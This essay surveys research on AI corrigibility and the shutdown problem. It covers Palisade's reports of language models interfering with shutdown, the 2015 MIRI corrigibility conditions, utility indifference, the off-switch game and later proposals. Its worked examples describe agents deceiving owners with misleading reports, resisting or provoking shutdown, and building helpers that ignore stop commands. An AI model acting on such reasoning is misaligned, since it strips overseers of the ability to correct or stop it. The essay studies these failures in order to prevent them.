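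In results Palisade announced in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 7 of 100 runs where the instructions told it to allow shutdown. It did so more often when Palisade left that instruction out. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), covered more models and reported rates as high as 97 per cent. The rates varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it came from the user.

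Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown can't always do both, and the original wording didn't make clear which came first. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in their tests. Palisade also found that clearer wording mattered, but reported that some models interfered with the shutdown even when the instructions were explicit.

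Their explanation fits the models whose resistance disappeared better than the coffee argument does. Clarifying an order to stop should make no difference to a robot that cares only about delivering coffee, because it would gain nothing by obeying. A model that does change its behaviour must give some weight to following instructions. The models that went on interfering are harder to explain this way, but they may have learned a habit of finishing tasks in training and be acting on it without weighing the consequences of a shutdown. An experiment could test this by keeping the instruction clear and varying how many problems are left, because a machine of Russell's kind should have less reason to resist when only one remains.

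## The 2015 conditions for an agent that accepts shutdown

By 2014 Omohundro and Bostrom had both argued that a machine with a goal would tend to resist shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues accepted this and asked how to design a capable agent that had no reason to resist. They tried out utility functions and worked out what each would lead an agent to do.

### How the paper came about

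Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI released the paper on 18 October 2014 with a notice, *New paper*, that introduced corrigibility as a new problem area in "Friendly AI research", MIRI's name for its field at the time. A workshop on AI and ethics had already accepted the paper. Soares presented it in January 2015 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, so some writers date it to 2014 and others to 2015.

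"Corrigible" is an old word meaning "correctable". In May 2014, Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for help naming the idea, and Robert Miles, known for his AI safety videos, suggested "corrigible reasoning". Years later, Yudkowsky thought he had coined the term himself, until somebody found the thread. In a blog post also called *Corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2017) credits Yudkowsky with the concept and Miles with the name.

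In 2025, MIRI researchers wrote on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the same paper had introduced the term "AI alignment problem". Their text was reprinted as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. The workshop version of the paper doesn't contain that phrase, though it does refer to a system "aligned with its programmers' motivations".

The paper's reference list has only eight entries. They include two works by Bostrom, one by Yudkowsky, and Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which Soares and colleagues cite for the claim that an agent with almost any utility function has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. The list includes nothing by Turing or Wiener. In a ten-page paper, that omission doesn't show that Soares and colleagues hadn't read them, but any evidence that Turing's remark influenced the shutdown button would have to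 come from elsewhere.

### What a corrigible agent does

Programmers who find a bug today can stop the program and change whatever they like. Soares and colleagues expect people to need this ability more as goals become more complex, because nobody is likely to specify a complex goal perfectly at the first attempt. They also expect the ability to become less dependable, because a capable system might be able to interfere with the shutdown or the changes.

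"Corrigibility" gives a real example of a system that met its specification in a way nobody intended. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. This did no harm, and the researchers could have started again, but a more capable system that had found such a solution might have a reason to stop them.

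Explaining the mistake to the system would not necessarily help. Suppose the owner of the greenhouse machine meant to give it the goal of maximising profit but entered kilograms of tomatoes instead. If she corrected the goal, the machine would switch to a more expensive variety and grow 600 kilograms instead of 900. The machine reads her emails and understands what she meant, but it still ranks outcomes by weight. Because the correction would lose 300 kilograms, the machine has a reason to keep her from noticing the mistake. It might even grow the expensive variety until she could no longer change its goal, and then go back to maximising weight. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

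Soares and colleagues break corrigibility down into four requirements. A corrigible agent should

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, which must be corrigible too.

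Meeting these requirements takes more than not resisting shutdown. If the wiring behind the greenhouse's off switch corrodes, a machine that never interferes with the switch might leave the wiring alone and say nothing, but a corrigible machine would tell the owner. "Corrigibility" presents the list as a minimum and later says that it is not yet clear what corrigible behaviour involves.

MIRI's research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* calls an agent corrigible only if it has no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive its operators. This is a stricter test, because a machine that can't reach its switch may still have an incentive to resist.

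Christiano uses the word "corrigible" much more broadly, for AI systems that help him find his mistakes, keep him informed and leave him in effective control of his resources. He also questions whether AI systems will typically have an incentive to resist shutdown. He describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which normally include being able to turn the agent off. It would stop when the overseer pressed the button because the overseer wanted it to. Christiano suspects that powerful AI systems will normally have preferences about their own utility functions, which Omohundro had treated as an odd exception.

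This is consistent with the 2015 paper, which claims only that almost all rational agents have the incentive. The disagreement is about which agents people will build. Christiano's agent also has to predict its overseer's preferences correctly. He thinks it would easily predict that people object to being misled. But he grants that learning to be corrigible doesn't protect an agent against failures in what it has learned.

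### The objection to penalties

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of making an agent corrigible by leaving its goal alone and subtracting utility whenever it deceives people, blocks the button or builds an agent without a button. A penalty above 0.93 was enough to stop the coffee robot from disabling its switch, but they argue that a penalized agent would still gain by avoiding correction. It would therefore look for ways to change the programmers' beliefs without meeting their definition of deception.

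Suppose the greenhouse owner penalises false statements about the electricity bill. The machine could still mislead her by truthfully telling her that this July's bill is lower than last January's, without mentioning that heating a greenhouse takes far more power in winter. If she added a penalty for misleading comparisons, the machine would have a reason to look for another way to mislead her.

"Corrigibility" argues that something has already gone wrong if a machine is searching for a way to resist its programmers, even if it never finds one. Programmers who expect the search to fail have still written a program that will harm them if it succeeds. The paper compares penalizing resistance to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil, instead of correcting the design. It argues against building a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

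The toaster comparison is persuasive about where to look for the fault, but less so as a general rule of engineering. The argument shows that penalties don't remove the underlying incentive, but they might still be useful as a second line of defence, like the fuses people put in appliances they believe are well designed.

It is also hard to say which search the machine should not run. An expected utility maximiser compares all its available actions, so it will evaluate a misleading message along with everything else, as the agents in the 2015 paper do. It is more reasonable to ask for an agent for which the misleading message never scores highest. A large enough penalty achieves this for every action it covers. The paper's objection is therefore strongest where programmers can't list all the ways of misleading someone, which is likely for any machine that talks to people.

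### Why they studied a button

Manipulation and deception are difficult to define mathematically, but a button is simpler because it is either pressed or not. Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction" and use it as a small model of the larger problem. They say twice that they don't expect anyone to use these methods to attach a literal shutdown button to a real agent.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains why it doesn't work to add code that switches an agent's utility function to one for shutting down as soon as somebody presses the button, if the agent understands its own design. Until the press, the agent judges everything by its ordinary function, and the switch counts as a loss under that function. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the press and, if it can edit its own code, to delete the lines that make the switch. For this reason, the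 2015 paper looks for a single utility function that covers behavior both before and after the press from the beginning.

The MIRI researchers now partly regret using shutdown as their example. They wish they had called the problem something like the "preference-learning problem", because they were asking how an agent could accept one more piece of information about what it should prefer. They ran workshops on it with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea. They also found the problem hard to explain to grantmakers and journal editors. Some readers concluded from the simple puzzles that MIRI expected AI itself to be simple and mathematical.

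The researchers argue that difficulties in a small model are likely to appear in real systems too, because real-world complications don't make the problem easier. One commenter objected that the difficulty may come from the model, which assumes an expected utility maximiser with separate beliefs and goals. In 2015, Soares and colleagues already thought it quite likely that the eventual account of corrigible reasoning would look nothing like their own framework, and that solutions might have to abandon utility maximisation.

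### The three-step model

The model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, *a*₁.
2. The programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a second action, *a*₂.

For the greenhouse machine, *a*₁ might be its work and its messages to the owner in June. On 1 July she either presses the button or doesn't. The machine then chooses *a*₂, such as running the greenhouse until September or shutting down. It knows how likely she is to press the button after each possible first action.

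The programmers begin with two utility functions. The normal one, *U*_N, is their first attempt to specify what they want from the agent, and they don't trust it. The shutdown one, *U*_S, equals *c* if the agent's second action counts as shutting down and is lower if it doesn't. Soares and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to assume the programmers can write *U*_S. If an agent has started to construct a building, for example, stopping all its heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of it might have to keep running for days.

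The most straightforward way to combine the two functions is

*U* = *U*_N if nobody presses the button, and *U* = *U*_S if somebody does.

To choose its first action, the agent works backwards. After a press it will shut down, because *c* is the higher of the two numbers available. If there is no press, it will choose whichever second action gives the most normal utility. Call that amount *v*(*a*₁), since it depends on what the agent did first. The expected utility of a first action is then

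P(no press) × *v*(*a*₁) + P(press) × *c*,

where both probabilities also depend on *a*₁.

By itself, *U*_S describes the same preferences whether *c* is 1 or 1,000, as long as the other number is lower. Once the programmers combine *U*_S with *U*_N, the size of *c* matters, because the agent compares *c* with what it could get by working.

### The five conditions

Soares and colleagues want a combined utility function that meets at least five conditions. In plain words, they are:

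1. If somebody presses the button, the agent should do best by shutting down. This excludes a robot that notices the press and carries on with its errand.
2. The agent should gain nothing by preventing a press. Otherwise it might jam the button or mislead the person who would press it.
3. It should gain nothing by pressing the button itself or by getting somebody else to press it. This excludes a machine that frightens its owner into switching it off.
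4. It should have a reason to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too. Without this condition, it could shut down obediently while its copies kept working.
5. Otherwise, it should maximise *U*_N. A machine that sits idle from the start could satisfy the other four conditions, but nobody would have any use for it.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem of helpers in a talk at Stanford in May 2016, available in abridged form as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He imagines Mickey Mouse, the sorcerer's apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*, trying to fit the broom with an off switch and finding that it has made other brooms to keep the cauldron full if anything happens to the first broom. It made them because extra brooms make a full cauldron slightly more likely, not because it has an instinct to reproduce.

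The conditions are narrower than the definition of a corrigible agent. None of them requires the agent to repair a broken button or report the damage. The conditions about causing and preventing a press cover only the agent's incentives to do so. A greenhouse machine that is neutral about its button might still stack pallets in front of the button if that were the most convenient place for them.

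Researchers were still trying to build agents that accept shutdown more than a decade later. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), presented at another AAAI workshop, discusses the values such agents should have. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) addresses the demand that the agent also be useful. According to its abstract, earlier work had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and the paper offers a method for making a corrigible version of nearly any goal without losing performance.

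### A shutdown reward that is too low

The combined function in the three-step model already satisfies the condition about shutting down after a button press. Whether it satisfies the conditions about preventing and causing a button press depends on *c*, the reward for shutting down.

Suppose the greenhouse machine's default plan for June will lead to 10 crates of tomatoes if nobody presses the button, and there is a 0.5 chance that the owner will press it. If she does, the machine shuts down and gets *c*, which we can also measure in crates. The default plan has an expected utility of

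0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c* = 5 + 0.5*c*.

The machine could instead spend some of June composing a reassuring but misleading report. This would reduce the harvest to 9 crates but lower the chance of a press to 0.1. The expected utility of this plan is

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*.

The misleading report is worth more than the default plan whenever the reward *c* is below 7.75. If *c* is 5, for example, the report is worth 8.6 and the default plan 7.5.

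The threshold is the value of *c* at which the report's expected gain equals its expected loss. The report moves 0.4 of the probability from an outcome worth *c* to one worth 10, a gain of 0.4 × (10 − *c*). It also loses one crate in the 0.9 of cases where nobody presses the button, an expected loss of 0.9. As *c* falls, the gain grows while the loss stays the same, so the gain eventually exceeds the loss. Theorem 1 in the paper is based on the same idea. If some action lowers normal utility but makes a press less likely, the agent will prefer it to the default once *c* is low enough.

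The chess robot and the coffee robot get nothing for being off, so they are like agents with *c* set at zero. With a reward of zero, the greenhouse machine would give up to 4.4 of its 10 crates to lower the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. Soares and colleagues point out that a low enough reward could make the agent resist even if *U*_N penalised resistance.

### A shutdown reward that is too high

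It might seem safest to make the reward for shutting down very generous. But suppose the machine could also compose an alarming report, which would again reduce the harvest to 9 crates but raise the chance of a press to 0.9. The expected utility of this plan is

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × *c* = 0.9 + 0.9*c*.

When *c* is above 10.25, this is better than the default plan, so the machine has a reason to get itself switched off. More generally, Theorem 2 states that if an action lowers normal utility but makes a press more likely, the agent will prefer it when *c* is high enough.

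| Reward for shutting down | Default plan | Misleading report to prevent a press | Alarming report to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

In each row, the machine picks the plan with the largest number, so it does what its owner wants only when the reward is 10.

An agent that seeks shutdown could be dangerous, because people press the shutdown button when a machine does something alarming. Soares and colleagues warn that if the agent can't press the button itself, it might do deliberate harm to convince its programmers to press it. The greenhouse machine, for example, might flood the seedlings.

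Rewards that look equal can also give an agent a reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown. In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky considers a robot that gets 1 for a full cauldron if nobody presses the button, and 1 for suspending itself safely if somebody does. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of filling the cauldron but is certain that it can suspend itself. Its expected reward is then 0.9 if nobody presses the button and 1 if somebody does, so it has a reason to get the button pressed. If suspending itself seemed riskier than filling the cauldron, it would have a reason to prevent the press.

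### The safe band

With these reports, the machine has no reason to interfere if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. The range extends much further below 10 than above it because a smaller harvest matters to the machine only if nobody presses the button. The machine will probably keep running after a report that prevents a press, so it expects to bear most of the loss, whereas a report that causes a press will probably spare it the loss.

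The band of safe rewards narrows as manipulation gets easier. If the machine gives up *k* crates to write either report, the band runs from 10 − 2.25*k* to 10 + 0.25*k*. When *k* is 0.1, that is 9.775 to 10.025. More capable machines will presumably find it easier to write persuasive reports, so a reward that was safe for an early version may not be safe for a later one.

When manipulation carries no penalty, only a reward of exactly 10 is safe. Soares and colleagues choose the reward this way in their simple model, where *c* equals the highest normal utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. The agent then gains nothing by making a button press more or less likely.

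Even with this value, the machine would have no incentive to avoid destroying the whole crop if doing so made a press certain. After the press, it would shut down and get 10, exactly what it expects from the default plan. This still meets the condition, which requires only that the machine have no incentive to destroy the crop.

The theorems also don't cover every kind of manipulation. If a misleading report happened to save work and raise the harvest to 10.5 crates, the machine would send it to get the larger harvest, and balancing the rewards would not stop it. Some actions that the theorems do cover are honest. *Corrigibility* gives the example of an agent that takes extra trouble to make a helper corrigible, which reassures the programmers and makes them less likely to press the button.

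A fixed reward has another problem, because the value of carrying on can change. Suppose the programmers set *c* at 10, and then hail breaks the greenhouse roof before the machine chooses its plan for June, cutting the value of the default plan to 6 crates. The reward for shutting down is now too high, and the machine has a reason to try to get its shutdown button pressed. If good weather instead raises the forecast to 14 crates, the same reward is too low. The programmers would need a reward that changed with the machine's expectations, and Armstrong's method of utility indifference is meant to provide one.

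## Whether one utility function can meet all the conditions

The shutdown reward that suited the greenhouse machine became too high or too low as soon as the weather changed. Armstrong described a remedy in *Utility Indifference*, a 2010 technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute. When people shut the agent down, it receives the utility it would have expected from carrying on, so it has no reason to prefer either outcome. Carey and Everitt (2023) describe this in *Human Control* as a finely tuned compensatory reward. Soares and colleagues built a version of this reward into their three-step model and checked it against their five conditions.

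### A reward that adjusts itself

The agent still has a normal utility function, *U*_N, and a shutdown function, *U*_S. The combined function is now

*U* = *U*_N if nobody presses the button, and *U* = *U*_S + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody does,

where *a*₁ is the agent's first action and

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*_N | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*_S | press; *a*₁].

Each E is the utility the agent expects in the case written to the right of the bar, given that first action. The *U*_N term is a bonus that makes up for the normal utility the agent loses when somebody presses the button. Subtracting the *U*_S term removes whatever the agent would have gained from the shutdown itself.

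Suppose *U*_S gives the greenhouse machine 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. If hail has cut the expected harvest to 6 crates, the correction is 6 − 1 = 5, so the machine gets 1 + 5 = 6 for shutting down after a press. If good weather has raised the forecast to 14 crates, the correction is 13 and the machine gets 14. The programmers don't need to predict the weather, because the machine calculates the correction from its own forecasts. In a model with more steps, it would need a new correction for every possible history of actions and observations.

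*U*_S alone determines what the agent does after a press, even though *U* also contains the correction *f*(*a*₁). By then the agent has already taken its first action, so *f*(*a*₁) adds the same amount to the utility of every remaining option and cannot affect which is best. The correction can therefore depend on what the agent will do after a press without making the definition circular.

For the same reason, an agent that sees the button pressed behaves exactly as if *U*_S were its only utility function (Theorem 3), so it shuts down.

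Theorem 4 is about the first action. Adding the correction to the expected value of *U*_S gives E[*U*_N | no press; *a*₁], which is also what the agent expects if nobody presses the button, so the probability of a press drops out. The misleading report that reduced the harvest to 9 crates is now worth 9, and so is the alarming one, while the default plan is worth 10. The programmers no longer have to hit a safe band. The machine will not give up any tomatoes, however few, to make a press more or less likely.

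The correction also gives the machine a reason to spare the crop, which the fixed reward did not always do. A plan that destroyed every plant and made a press 99 per cent likely would be worth 0, because the machine would harvest nothing if the press didn't come. (If a press were completely certain, there would be no unpressed case to average over, and the formula would be undefined.)

Theorem 5 follows from Theorem 4 and the definition of *U*. Until it sees whether somebody has pressed the button, the agent acts exactly like a *U*_N maximiser that believes nobody will press it. If nobody does, it goes on maximising *U*_N. This seems to satisfy the condition that the agent otherwise do its normal job, though it does the job oddly. For example, the greenhouse machine might order fertiliser for August even if it knows that its owner will switch it off on 1 July.

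### Machinery that nobody can stop

A problem arises when the agent builds something. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project with heavy machinery and will write the machines' control software. It could write software that safely stops the machines when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this takes slightly more work.

Suppose the extra work reduces normal utility by 0.01, and machinery that keeps running after a press reduces shutdown utility by 1,000.

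| | Machinery that stops | Machinery that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility without a press | 10 | 10.01 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 1 | −999 |
| Correction | 9 | 1,009.01 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 10.01 |

The correction fully compensates the agent for the botched shutdown, so the agent prefers the machinery that doesn't stop. Theorem 6 generalises this. The agent prefers whichever action is better by *U*_N, however small the advantage and however much worse it makes a shutdown. The agent still obeys its own button, but it has no reason to make an effort to ensure that its helpers do. The same goes for new processes it starts and changes it makes to its own code.

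Theorem 5 explains why. An agent that behaves as though nobody will ever press the button has no use for equipment that responds to it. Soares and colleagues therefore think the fault is fairly basic to the balancing method. They say Armstrong's own version avoids it, but the resulting agent acts as if it had incorrect beliefs and so accepts bad gambles.

### Pressing the button after bad news

Their other counterexample is a coin toss. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if tails, so just watching is worth 5 on average. It can instead build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

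The agent values each plan by the utility it expects if the button stays unpressed. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so it values this plan at 10. The coin is still just as likely to land tails, but when it does, the arm presses the button and the correction gives the agent the utility it would have expected from heads.

Theorem 4 doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the agent won't give up any normal utility just to change how likely a press is. The arm matters to the agent because it determines *which* outcomes come with a press.

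This is harmless with a coin, but the same reasoning favours wild gambles. Suppose the greenhouse machine could plant a rare variety with a 1 per cent chance of yielding 30 crates and a 99 per cent chance of yielding none. If it can get the button pressed whenever the crop fails, planting the rare variety is worth 30 to it, against 10 for ordinary tomatoes. If it can't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after a failure so that its owner presses it. And if she tends to press the button when the machine gets what it regards as good news, it has a reason to change that habit. The corrected function therefore breaks the conditions against causing a press and against preventing one, which Theorem 4 had seemed to guarantee.

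Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a fault that the philosopher David Lewis found in evidential decision theory. That theory ranks actions by what they indicate about the world as well as by what they bring about. As a possible repair, they suggest that the agent could ask what would happen if something kept the button from being pressed, however the coin landed. Holding back the arm doesn't turn tails into heads, so building it would be worth only 5.

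According to Carey and Everitt, a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor called causal indifference works in this way. They also say it gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building helpers that ignore shutdown commands, which would deal with the construction example. But it gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may press the button at the wrong time or not at all.

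### How much a working button is worth

In the construction example, two of the five conditions conflict. One requires the agent to build only helpers that obey shutdown commands, and another requires it to maximise *U*_N otherwise. A strict *U*_N maximiser takes the extra 0.01 and leaves the machinery unstoppable, so an agent that gives up the 0.01 to keep the machinery stoppable is no longer strictly maximising *U*_N.

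Requiring the agent to put its shutdown behaviour above everything else would be a mistake. Soares and colleagues point out that it might then use valuable resources to verify repeatedly that it could still shut down. A machine running a greenhouse, for example, might test its switch every minute and grow few tomatoes. Somebody has to decide how much normal utility to give up for a working button, because the conditions don't specify an amount.

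"Corrigibility" (2015) concluded that nobody had a solution and that perhaps no simple combination of the two functions would work. This is far from a proof of impossibility, because the paper's theorems show only that one formula fails. The paper also treats at least the coin problem as probably fixable.

### Machines that are unsure of their goal

The best-known alternative is to make the machine uncertain about what it should achieve, so that it has a reason to listen to people. Soares and colleagues had considered this and found it insufficient. Suppose a machine must maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, but has to learn what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist if people tried to turn it off to stop it drugging everyone. It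 is uncertain about which drug to use but certain that its goal is satisfaction, so it treats complaints only as evidence that it has more to do.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a more favourable result with the off-switch game. In the game, a robot's objective is to do what is best for the person it serves, but it is uncertain how much a possible act is worth to that person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

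Suppose the act is worth +40 with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, the same as switching off. A rational person who knows the act's value will allow it at +40 and switch the robot off at −60. Waiting for the person's decision therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24, all of which the robot would lose by disabling its switch.

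If *u* is the unknown value of the act, waiting for a rational person to decide is worth E[max(*u*, 0)] to the robot, and deciding alone is worth max(E[*u*], 0). Waiting is never worth less, and the two are equal when the robot already knows whether the act is good or bad, because the person then has nothing to tell it.

Waiting is worth less if the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly one time in ten, it is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 60 = 19.2, which is still much better than going ahead. But if the robot is 95 per cent sure that the act is worth +40, going ahead is worth 35 and waiting for the same person is worth only 33.9, so the robot doesn't wait.

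The game belongs to the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) framework, in which a machine tries to help a person whose values it must infer from the person's behavior. Carey and Everitt accept that in some toy problems this approach meets all the conditions in the 2015 paper. Unlike Armstrong's correction, it gives the machine a reason to keep the switch working, because the switch carries information useful to the machine.

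### When the programmers make a mistake

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this reason disappears if the programmers made an error in the machine's account of what people might value. In his example, the machine chooses between a safe route worth 1 to the person and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value is correct. One time in ten, the programmers get a sign wrong, and the machine treats the −50 as +54.

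A machine with the error values the risky route at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person says can make it take the safe route. In 5 per cent of all cases, the machine has the error and the risky route is really worth −50. These cases lower the person's average outcome by 2.5, while the remaining cases can raise it by at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Adding a shutdown option along the risky route doesn't help, because the faulty machine receives the order to shut down but still rates carrying on as better under every possibility it considers.

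Carey then tries some repairs. If the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the person can order it to take the safe route and shut it down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average, since a correct machine earns 1 and a faulty one 0. But a faulty machine will take a detour around the point where the button works if it can find one. A large reward for shutting down makes even correct machines shut down, so the person gets nothing. A simple form of utility indifference works if the detour slightly lowers the machine's utility, but fails if the detour slightly raises it, for example because the machine can reuse the button's hardware.

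Carey chose the sign error and the sizes of the losses to make the person lose, so the example isn't evidence of how common such failures would be. His argument about the purpose of an off switch is harder to answer. People want one in case everything else has gone wrong, including the program that is supposed to work out what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem remains true, but it assumes that this program starts with the right set of possibilities.

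The drugging machine makes the same mistake in a different form, because none of the goals it considers is the one its makers had in mind. A machine could avoid this by being uncertain about everything that might matter, but Carey thinks reasoning over all possible worlds and values is quite intractable. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even with large errors elsewhere, and a slight incentive for the machine to keep it. He thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a machine within CIRL, so he objects only to relying on uncertainty alone.

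### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) returns to the correction term and claims to satisfy all five conditions. His agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that changes the petrol reward to −2. Unless the agent influences them, they press it at the end of the sixth step. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

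In Holtman's simulations, the uncorrected agent lobbies to delay the button press whenever it has any lobbying power. With enough power, it delays the press beyond the end of the run. Holtman then adds a correction that the agent itself calculates when the button is pressed. At every level of lobbying power shown, the corrected agent builds petrol cars for six steps, accepts the press and switches to electric cars.

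Holtman also makes the reward function part of the world, so the agent can rewrite it and other things can damage it. This gives the agent a reason to protect the function, including the part that applies after the shutdown button is pressed. The 2015 model puts the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, and Holtman argues that this is partly why its agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

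This doesn't fully deal with helpers. With the correction alone, the agent is indifferent between building a second petrol-car line that it can stop and one that it can't. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's prospects after a press would fall below a set minimum, and the agent then builds the line it can stop. But the penalty gives it no reason to do so when the line makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown function counts finished cars. For cases like this, he assumes that advanced agents will usually want helpers they can stop and redirect, since their own plans may change. That is plausible, but he doesn't prove it.

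The penalty also changes the condition about the agent's normal job. Holtman proves that before anyone presses the button, his agent acts exactly like one that maximises the normal reward *plus the penalty*. His answer to the question the 2015 paper left open is, in effect, to penalise the agent for lacking a minimum ability to shut down.

Holtman's proofs cover only worlds that are not too hostile. He imagines a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it will delete its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then it lobbies. Adding a penalty for changing its reward function raises the number of cars needed to about 5,000, but a very large penalty would lead the agent to guard against giant meteorites. Even without the cat, the agent would disable the button if doing so happened to increase production by as little as 1 per cent. Holtman therefore wants engineers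 to make tampering take a lot of physical resources, for example by having the agent treat the absence of regular, cryptographically signed permission messages as a button press.

Carey and Everitt group Holtman's design with the other indifference methods and conclude that no algorithm yet satisfies all the 2015 criteria. This contradicts Holtman less than it seems to, because they use the 2015 paper's broad definition of corrigibility, which includes not deceiving people, while he uses its five conditions for a shutdown button. Holtman concedes that an agent can provably satisfy every condition and still be less corrigible than we would like.

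### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that these difficulties arise for a much wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers. He describes agents by their preferences between possible futures, including futures that involve chance, and proves three theorems.

His First Theorem links an agent's preferences about the button to its behaviour. Suppose the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of whatever it prefers, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Suppose also that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. Given one further technical condition, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers the button pressed, as long as tampering has no other effects.

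An agent might escape this theorem by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem makes that difficult. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run. When two runs are the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

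Suppose the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run. In a long run it prefers three facts to two, so it must also prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent about at most six, so in at least 30 it cares how long it runs. An agent that makes fine enough distinctions to be useful will often care whether somebody presses the button.

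The Third Theorem covers tampering that uses up time or resources. An agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 facts now will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown at the next step, if that lets it discover the 101. More patient agents will give up more. Making agents less patient would help, but a machine needs patience to carry out long projects.

Anyone who wants a safe agent therefore has to find a condition in the theorems that an agent could violate and still be useful. Thornley considers training the agent to dislike tampering, but he doubts that anyone could tell whether the dislike was general and strong enough. He treats Armstrong's indifference as a violation of the condition that preferences not depend on which other options are available, and cites the failures that Soares and colleagues found. He says he is also working on agents that violate completeness.

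An agent with incomplete preferences can have a *preferential gap* between two prospects, meaning it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between a short run and a long run that each had three facts, adding one fact to the long run would make it prefer the long run. With a gap, it might still have no preference. Such an agent could prefer more facts to fewer in runs of equal length but have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs, so the argument that a useful agent must often care about the button would not apply to it.

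This removes a reason to tamper, but does not show that the agent will leave the button alone, since an agent without a preference might still tamper with it. Omohundro's vulnerabilities suggest another objection. The agent might exchange a long run with five facts for a short run with three, and then exchange that for a long run with four. It has no preference against either exchange, yet it ends up one fact worse off. It could avoid this by remembering what it had given up and refusing anything worse, but somebody would have to train it to do so.

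### Agents that want to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, drop the condition that an agent must not cause its shutdown button to be pressed. They propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People get useful work from these agents by blocking their access to the button until the agents complete their tasks.

In one example, the button is in a safe that the agent could open on its own only by cracking cryptographic codes. While it can't crack them, it works for people in exchange for access. If it learns how, it opens the safe and shuts itself down. The goal thus acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability, so nobody has to watch for that ability directly.

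They argue, without proving a theorem, that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and that developers could reward an agent in training each time it pressed a shutdown button. They also argue that an agent told to make at least a thousand paperclips may, like the coffee robot, never be quite sure that it has finished and so keep gathering resources, whereas an agent that has shut down can't do anything further. They suggest that a thinking agent couldn't falsely believe it had shut down, if shutdown means that the agent no longer exists.

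The 2015 paper already contained the main objection, that too high a reward for shutdown gives the agent a reason to do harm so that people will press the button. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is not so serious, because an agent that tried to disempower people first would risk being stopped before it reached its goal, and people who noticed the attempt could let it shut down.

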